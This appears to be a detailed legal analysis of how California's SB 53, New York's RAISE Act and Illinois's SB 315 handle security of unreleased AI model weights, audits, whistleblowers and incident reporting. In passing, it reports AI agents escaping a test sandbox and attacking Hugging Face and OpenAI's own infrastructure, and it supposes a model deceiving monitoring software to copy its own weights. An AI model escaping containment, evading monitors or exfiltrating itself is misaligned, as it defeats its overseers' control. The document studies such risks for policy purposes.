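When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, he objected mainly to its focus on the largest models, which determined who had to comply. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was deployed in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That criticism makes more sense for a chatbot's everyday uses than for theft, since a thief can use a model for purposes unrelated to where its developer deployed it.

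Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

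Newsom's veto message never mentions the cybersecurity duty, model weights, advanced persistent threats or the audits, and it refers to the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill. This silence doesn't mean he approved of these provisions, because a veto message doesn't have to address every clause. His demand for evidence is the part of the message most relevant to the security duty, which required developers to match their defenses to the dangers of a model they had not yet trained.

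## What does California's SB 53 require for unreleased weights?

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer choose how to protect its unreleased weights, but requires it to follow the approach it chooses. Section 22757.12(a) requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh, in the text on AGORA, is the developer's "cybersecurity practices" for securing unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

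### What the wording demands

The law requires developers to put the practices in their published frameworks in place and keep following them. It leaves those practices largely unspecified and doesn't mention encryption, guards, background checks or any other measure. Shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

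SB 53 only requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating standards and using third parties, so a developer that explained why it does neither has probably complied. A developer whose framework commits it to a published security standard must follow that standard, but only because it made the commitment. Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. Brookings, for example, writes that frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments.

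The Attorney General could still argue that SB 53 sets a minimum standard. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a page announcing that the company takes security seriously might not count as one. That argument would work against an empty document, but probably not against a modest plan that the developer follows. The Legislature seems to have accepted this limit. It wrote in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

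The security item is also narrower than the duty in SB 1047, which covered unauthorized access and misuse. If an intruder steals an engineer's password and questions an unreleased model on the developer's own servers about nerve agents, the item doesn't require the framework to address this, because the intruder hasn't changed or moved the weights. "Unauthorized" presumably means without the developer's permission, so the item also leaves out a copy that the developer knowingly gives to a careless business partner.

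"Internal parties" plainly includes employees. It probably doesn't include the model itself, since the statute otherwise uses "party" for people and organizations. The risk that a model might copy its own weights outside the developer's systems fits more naturally under the tenth subject, which covers risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The item also leaves a small gap at the start of training. It protects only the weights of a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it doesn't cover a copy saved before training passes that number. For a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations, protection would begin about a third of the way through. SB 1047 would have required protections before training began.

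### Two developers

Suppose developer A's framework promises to keep its strongest model's weights in hardware-isolated storage, on machines physically cut off from the company's ordinary network. The project runs over budget, and A never builds the storage. The weights stay on A's usual servers, behind encryption and close monitoring. Developer B promises only ordinary access controls, and implements all of them: passwords, a second login step and a list of engineers who may open the files.

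A is in breach because it has neither implemented nor complied with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A is in breach even though nobody has stolen its weights and its servers are better protected than B's. B has kept its promise, so it is not in breach. If a foreign intelligence service copied B's weights next month, B might have to report the theft, but the theft wouldn't by itself put B in breach of its framework.

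A could have avoided the problem by writing that it planned to build isolated storage by a certain date. It could also have replaced its promise with one like B's, since SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks without anyone's approval. The new version would protect A from then on, but it wouldn't excuse earlier violations of the old one.

A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a developer to promise less. Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and investors can compare the two frameworks and see that B's is thin. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the security section they can read. SB 53's duties are also "cumulative" with duties under existing law, so people harmed after a theft could still sue B for negligence, and a court could consider whether ordinary access controls were good enough.

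### When are weights "unreleased"?

Developers sell access to many models through online services while keeping the weights private. The natural reading is that those weights are still unreleased, and the text of SB 53 further supports it. The Act uses "deploy" to mean making a model available, which includes letting a third party use it. If the drafters had wanted protection to end when customers could use a model, they could have limited the security item to models the developer had not deployed. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes, and the risk from storing a model continues after launch.

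A developer could point to the "release date" in transparency reports. It could also argue that "unreleased" must exclude something, because the definition of a critical safety incident refers to the weights of any frontier model. On the broader reading, the word does exclude weights that anyone can download.

The phrase's history is less helpful because it supports two readings. AI companies' 2023 promise to the White House covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but SB 53 uses only "unreleased." If the promise covered two groups of weights, California may have left out private weights used in products already on sale. If it covered only weights that were both proprietary and unreleased, California widened the category by dropping "proprietary."

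Official explanations don't settle what "unreleased" means. The committee's analysis of the bill repeats the statutory wording, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in August, says only that frameworks describe developers' "safety and security practices". The Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover the term. SB 53 lets the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) make regulations only to designate federal rules that could substitute for California's incident reporting. A court may have to decide the meaning if the Attorney General brings a case that depends on it. Anthropic describes its own framework as covering "how we protect model weights", without limiting that to models not yet on sale.

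If a developer licenses a copy of its weights to a bank that runs the model in the bank's own data center, the weights are probably still unreleased because the public doesn't have them. The framework should therefore describe how the developer expects the bank to protect them. SB 1047's duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but SB 53 has no such limit. Stolen weights that a thief posts online are probably also unreleased under the statute, because a release is ordinarily the owner's decision, but by then the developer can do little to secure them.

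Once a developer openly publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to describe how it stops people from copying them. It may still hold related, unreleased weights that are more dangerous, such as versions without safety training. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections from models while training and experimenting with them. A developer that published the safe version of such a model would still need practices for securing the version without protections.

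Open release leaves a gap for tampering. If a developer serves customers with an exact copy of its published model, an intruder could alter that copy to remove its refusals, and the framework's security item wouldn't apply because the weights are already public. SB 1047 would have required protection against this. The security item would still cover a privately fine-tuned version, because its weights are unreleased. The other parts of the framework also apply to open models. Before publishing one, the developer must follow whatever process it has set out for reviewing its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards.

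### Redactions, changes and false statements

Because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

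The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 does not require it to send the full version to anyone. If A redacted the paragraph promising isolated storage, the public would never learn that A had failed to build it. The promise would probably still bind A, because the framework is the set of protocols A wrote, not the edited copy on its website. The Attorney General could ask for the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

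Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. After making a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This lets a company tighten its defenses as soon as it learns of a new kind of attack, but it can also loosen them just as quickly to save money, and outsiders may not find out for a month.

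SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and by a large frontier developer about carrying out its framework. If A falsely told reporters that its isolated storage was running, it would commit a second violation, as well as breaking its promise. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who relied on a plausible but wrong report from the engineering team might qualify, but one who never asked would be less likely to.

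### Employees who know

A's own engineers are the people most likely to discover that it has no isolated storage. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include some thefts of weights, so an engineer who guards the weights should qualify. The law protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not those who go to journalists. A developer may not punish employees for making protected reports or use a contract to prevent them from doing so.

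The whistleblower rules protect people who report a broken framework promise more readily than people who report a weak one. An engineer at A needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, and breaking a framework promise is a violation. An engineer at B who thinks the access controls are far too weak has a harder case, because B is following its framework. That engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that B's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

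Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any executive the report accuses. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Legislature removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, which matters for security because companies often hire outside firms to test their defenses. Employees not covered by these protections can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

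### From required safeguards to disclosure

The expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 gave California its reasons for changing its approach. According to a release from Senator Wiener's office, its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. The report based its principles on "trust but verify" and aimed to reduce material risks while considering the importance of innovation. It didn't endorse a particular bill.

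SB 53's findings cite the report, and the law reverses SB 1047's approach. Under SB 1047, the developer had to provide reasonable protections, and its written protocol was evidence of whether it had done so. SB 53 instead requires the developer to comply with the document itself. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the result as a lighter touch, with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices".

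The Legislature removed much of the bill's verification before passing it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and made developers publish their risk assessments for models used internally. To meet opponents' concerns, the Legislature dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and let developers send summaries of those assessments confidentially to Cal OES.

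### Who checks?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

The objection applies especially to weights. Anyone can ask a public chatbot about a pathogen and see whether it refuses, but outsiders can't check who has access to a company's storage servers. When a large developer deploys a new model, its transparency report must summarize the steps it took to fulfill its framework, so the public can hold it to those statements. The law doesn't require such a report for a model the developer keeps in-house. Cal OES receives regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from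 internal use of models, but the developer writes those summaries.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that lawmakers who regulate AI too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Disclosure produces evidence for later laws and meanwhile lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices. An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some support. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A security checklist drafted in 2025 would probably have concentrated on human hackers and dishonest staff, not AI agents.

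That is a good reason not to write specific defenses into a statute, but it doesn't show that nobody should check the defenses a company has promised. An auditor could check whether A had built the storage it had promised, even if no law said what storage A should have. The audits in the earlier version of SB 53 could have done this while leaving every technical choice to the developer. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, since they want government bodies to verify companies' claims and say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Cuéllar, who co-led the state's expert group, co-wrote their report, so it isn't a fully independent defense.

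### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect and concerned a different part of a framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model at that level acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

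OpenAI denied any violation. It said that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

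The dispute shows how a developer's own drafting could weaken the duty to secure weights. If A had promised isolated storage "for models that require it", it could argue about which models those were, and SB 53 doesn't say who should get the benefit of the doubt. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

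Attorney General Rob Bonta was by then building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a Cal OES official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Senator Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he still thought the law was strong but didn't consider the work finished.

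Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still resemble SB 53 violations. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its internal policies, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.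 Such access to a system that holds model weights could let an intruder copy or alter them.

According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition statute. Nonprofits can't collect SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General may seek.

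Neither lawsuit has established that a developer broke SB 53, and the Midas Project's accusation remains unproven. The state's complaint shows how hard it can be to check a company's security, even with a subpoena. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI had answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

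## How do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 differ from SB 53?

New York and Illinois copied California's wording on unreleased weights, and each added a form of oversight that California lacks. New York created an office with power to write rules, and Illinois will require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York's legislature first passed a much stronger security provision but replaced it within a year.

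### New York's protocol of June 2025

As first passed, the RAISE Act required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The New York State Senate's text of that version required the protocol to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for models within the developer's control. Those protections, if successfully implemented, had to "appropriately reduce" the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

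This put New York's first text between SB 1047 and SB 53. The developer wrote the plan, as in SB 53, but a plan that described weak protections wouldn't have met the definition of a protocol. Developer B's passwords, second login step and list of approved engineers are enough under SB 53, but New York's attorney general could have argued under the first text that they do little against a foreign intelligence service, and that B therefore had no valid protocol.

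The text didn't define "sophisticated actors", a phrase that SB 1047 also used, but the phrase plainly includes nation-state attackers. Developers would have had to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk from such actors, and only the risk of access or misuse that led to critical harm. The requirement was therefore not aimed at a rival that stole the weights to sell a cheaper chatbot.

The duty began at deployment, so a company that had deployed nothing could have kept a finished model in storage without a protocol. Using a model in-house counted as deployment unless the use was for training, development or evaluation.

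The first text also required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. The ban mainly concerned what users might do with the model, but it could also have applied to security. Serving millions of customers usually requires copies of the weights in many data centers, and each data center is another place they could be stolen. A developer that could secure one data center but not thirty would arguably have had to keep its most dangerous model in that one. The attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance and demanded the protocol with only the redactions federal law required.

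### The bargain behind the rewrite

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. New York calls such changes chapter amendments. The governor signs a bill as it stands, and lawmakers pass the agreed changes in the next session. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," Hochul wrote in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers introduced the bill containing the changes on 6 January 2026.

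Hochul gave consistency as her reason, saying the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to CIO Dive. She was also under pressure from industry. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors complained that large technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before she signed the bill. It's hard to tell how much each of these counted, because a governor who wanted one standard for both states would have copied California's law, as would one who wanted to satisfy companies that already had to comply with SB 53.

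The old article may have been in force for a few days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law, but Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing that date until 27 March.

### What New York lost and kept

New York replaced the RAISE Act's old security provision with California's. Developers no longer have to plan for sophisticated actors, and the Act no longer expressly requires their protections to be reasonable. Like California's, the new provision doesn't cover intruders who misuse a model without altering or moving its weights. New York also dropped the ban on risky deployment. The attorney general can now sue under the Act only for a civil penalty, and would have to use another law to seek a court order to fix weak security.

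The new text is broader in a few respects. A large frontier developer's framework must cover its frontier models even if it has deployed none of them. The security item explicitly mentions tampering and "internal parties", which the old one covered only in general terms. Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw "a lot of similarities" between the old protocol and the new framework, and thought the framework put more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. That comparison is fair overall, but the two differ greatly on security because only the old protocol had to meet a legal standard.

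New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. It also kept a territorial limit that matters more for unreleased models than for products. Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A chatbot sold across the country easily meets that test. But the act may not cover a model that a company trains in Texas, decides is too dangerous to offer, and uses only at its San Francisco headquarters. Coverage could depend on whether anyone in the company's New York office worked on the model.

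### How much detail is "in detail"?

New York and California require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects, but the wording of the requirement differs. The rewritten New York text, from the New York State Senate, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York and California frameworks as identical despite this difference.

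A company can describe its approach to weight security in two sentences, by saying it limits access to staff who need it and watches for unusual transfers. To describe in detail how it handles weight security, it would presumably have to explain who can copy the files, who approves a request, and what happens when an engineer with access resigns. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a vague security section could itself be a violation. Weak security would not be a violation if the section described it thoroughly, so Developer B could comply by describing its passwords and its list of engineers at length.

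A more detailed framework contains more promises that a developer can break and more information that a thief can use. Companies will therefore want to redact more, and New York allows the same redactions as California. Still, a developer has little reason to write three frameworks when one can satisfy all three laws, and New York's wording is the most demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws together "a de facto national compliance standard". If so, New York's wording may influence what developers publish everywhere.

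### Can the new office set security standards?

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some parts of the final Act as "a marked departure", even though the amendment brought it closer to California's law. The most important addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and their cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT will receive incident reports and summaries of risk from in-house use, much as Cal OES does in California. But it can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", while Cal OES can make regulations only about federal substitutes for incident reporting.

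DIGIT probably can't use that power to tell developers how to protect their weights. Under the Act, the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as information after an incident, plans for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. In its findings, the legislature likewise calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". A rule also needs a provision to implement, and the legislature removed the one requiring reasonable protections.

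In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. Lawmakers had tried and failed to agree on their own restrictions. A rule requiring hardware-isolated storage for weights would face the same objection, and a developer could add that lawmakers had passed a general security standard and then repealed it.

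However, the list of examples is expressly open-ended and follows a general power to make rules. DIGIT could plausibly define "unreleased", which no other official body has done, or specify what a framework must contain to count as detailed. If it required every framework to state which kinds of attacker the developer's protections are meant to stop, that would be a rule about publication, but a company that had to admit it was planning only for amateurs might spend more on security.

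Governor Hochul seems to read the RAISE Act broadly. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A shutdown requirement would go well beyond reporting, and her reading doesn't expand the state's powers under the Act. A new statute would be a safer way to impose such a requirement.

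The most useful rule for weight security may be one requiring developers to send DIGIT their frameworks. The Act allows redactions in documents that a developer "publishes", so DIGIT could probably demand the full security section, which would restore some of what the state lost in the rewrite. But one state office would then hold several companies' unredacted security plans, making it a target for the hackers those plans are meant to stop. The Act exempts incident reports and summaries of in-house risk from New York's public records law, but it doesn't mention frameworks, so DIGIT would have to rely on that law's general exceptions to withhold them.

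### Registration and preparations in New York

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. This list could reveal a foreign investor, although owning shares doesn't give anyone access to the weights. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or a model changes owners.

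The Act doesn't say that DIGIT may reject a statement because a company's security is poor, though the filing requirement looks a little like a license. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might cite that phrase to ask about security, and a developer might answer that the Act limits the form to names, addresses and owners.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026. On 10 November, Hochul announced the opening of the portal where large developers register (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026). She also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, which will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks.

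The center may have to do that for the security of weights. Its researchers can query a model through an ordinary account and evaluate a company's published framework, but they can't learn from either how the company stores its weights, and the RAISE Act gives them no right to inspect its servers. Lending the center a copy of the weights would create another risk. The Act exempts the Empire AI consortium, whose computers the center will use, so the main RAISE Act document on protecting that copy would be the lending company's framework.

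Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act on 17 November. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement under Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. According to *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026), the unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. ASSET will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, so it will have to divide its attention between weight security and more visible harms. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, which could alert ASSET to a theft, but neither office will routinely learn that a developer has broken a security promise if no theft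 has yet resulted.

### What starts when in Illinois

Under the enrolled version of Illinois's SB 315, the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The other duties start a year earlier, when the Act takes effect.

| Duty under SB 315 | Starts |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports for new models | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
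| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework, including weight security | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if later |

During 2027, Illinois will forbid a large developer from making materially false statements about complying with "its frontier AI framework", even though the state will not require developers to have one that year. Most large developers will already have a framework for California. If a company falsely announces in mid-2027 that it has built the isolated storage its California framework promises, Illinois's attorney general could probably sue over the announcement, but it is unclear whether the attorney general could sue over the missing storage.

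Illinois's disclosure statement closely follows New York's, but developers must renew it every year and file it with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act gives that agency no general rulemaking power like DIGIT's. Illinois also protects more employees than California does. Its Act includes California's protections for staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. New York's rewritten article has no whistleblower section.

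Illinois is also more willing to defer to federal law. California and New York let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of their own incident-reporting rules. Illinois would treat a developer that followed such a rule as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it met the federal requirements. A qualifying federal rule must require comparable incident reports and audits and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The bill doesn't require the rule to protect weights, so a developer might one day avoid Illinois's security item by following a federal rule that has no such item.

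### What an auditor could find out

Beginning in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) classifies the law as a "testing requirement", which is misleading because the law requires the auditor to check the company's compliance, not to test its models for dangerous abilities.

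The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor would still want to be hired again the next year, a familiar weakness in the auditing of company accounts. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The bill doesn't mention cybersecurity experts. One could argue that an auditor needs them to be competent to audit a security promise, but a firm whose specialists study chatbot behavior might still qualify.

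An Illinois auditor should catch developer A, which promised hardware-isolated storage and never built it. SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, so A couldn't hide the promise by redacting it. The auditors would ask for evidence of the storage, find none, and report a material deviation along with A's explanation. They must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

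Developer B would do better, although its security is worse. The auditor would compare B's list of engineers with the records of who opened the files and, if they matched, report that B had complied. The Act asks for recommendations on improving compliance, not security, and B already complies. An auditor could volunteer an opinion that passwords won't keep out a foreign intelligence service, but B would be free to ignore it. A favorable audit may also lead readers to think B's weights are safer than they are.

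Checking whether a developer has kept its promises can take more than reading documents. If a developer has promised that no single employee can copy the weights, the surest test is to have someone try. The Act refers to access to "materials" but doesn't mention access to machines or attempted break-ins. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards and describe their methods in the report, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditors ran hands-on tests or only reviewed documents, unless the developer has redacted the description.

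Auditors are a security risk, as a critic of SB 1047 pointed out. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes, copy documents or remove anything. These restrictions would make theft through an auditor harder, but would also slow a thorough audit, particularly of a complicated computer network.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. If A had removed the isolated storage from its public framework, it could probably remove the auditor's finding about the storage too. But A would have to keep the full report while a frontier model was deployed and for five years afterwards, so an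 investigator with a subpoena would know which document to ask for. California's Department of Justice had no such report to request when it investigated OpenAI.

California may yet catch up. According to StateScoop, Governor Newsom ordered state officials in September 2026 to speed up a new system for independently auditing the safety of AI models and to explore further requirements for developers of the most advanced ones. An audit of a model's behavior doesn't cover the servers that hold its weights, so California would have to explicitly require an audit of those servers if it wanted a check on SB 53's weight-security item.

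## What must a developer report, and what can it be fined, if its weights are stolen?

None of the three enacted laws requires a developer to report the theft of its weights unless the theft leads to a death, an injury or enormous damage. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed, the developer would probably have had to report the theft to the authorities within 72 hours.

Suppose a developer trains a model, finds in tests that it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and doesn't release it. A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, and the developer's security team discovers the theft. As far as anyone knows, the thieves haven't used the model and nobody has fallen ill.

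### Reporting a theft under the older texts

In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, theft of a model's weights is a safety incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. The developer would have had to report the theft to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. In this case, the report would have been due on Thursday morning.

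The word "demonstrably" gave developers more to report if they had been careful enough to test their models. The developer could hardly have denied that the risk had increased, because its own tests showed what the model could do. A developer that had not yet tested its model could more easily have disputed the increase, since it would have had no evidence either way.

The first RAISE text, from the New York State Senate, had a similar test and the same three-day deadline, with reports going to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. But it excluded harm by outsiders that better precautions could not reasonably have prevented or reduced. A developer with excellent defenses could have argued that this exclusion covered an attack by the foreign government, so the theft had not increased the risk of a critical harm and did not have to be reported.

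### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois share a list of four kinds of critical safety incident. *California SB 53* (2025) includes unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration of weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has injured nobody doesn't qualify. The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but this doesn't cover a theft that has caused no such harm. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a theft without injury wouldn't qualify even if it were a loss of control.

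The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an injury. If the model had tricked the monitoring software and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would probably have had to report it, but it doesn't have to report human spies copying the same weights, even though that may be more dangerous to the public.

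The New York State Senate's rewritten RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 repeat the list, including the injury condition. Readers of short summaries of the laws can miss that condition. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists unauthorized transfer of weights as reportable in its opening summary and mentions the condition only further down. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to "certain unauthorized access" without explaining which access counts.

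A single injury anywhere in the world is enough to meet the condition. Suppose that eight months after the theft, a technician in the foreign government's laboratory catches a virus that the stolen model helped to grow. If an infection counts as a bodily injury, the theft is now a critical safety incident. But the developer might never hear about an accident in a secret laboratory or connect it with its own model, so it could know about the theft for years without ever having to report it.

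The condition can also be met for reasons that have little to do with the model. If a burglar breaks a guard's wrist while stealing the storage drives, the exfiltration has arguably resulted in bodily injury, even if the model on the drives is harmless.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Text | Report required for the theft alone? | Deadline for a reportable incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
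| SB 1047 | Yes, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Probably, on a similar test | 72 hours | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| SB 315 | No | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

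The enacted laws apply these deadlines to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, though developers may be able to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead. Morrison Foerster advises developers to build an incident-detection process that can meet the shorter deadlines. A company that can meet the New York and Illinois deadlines has little reason to wait the 15 days California allows.

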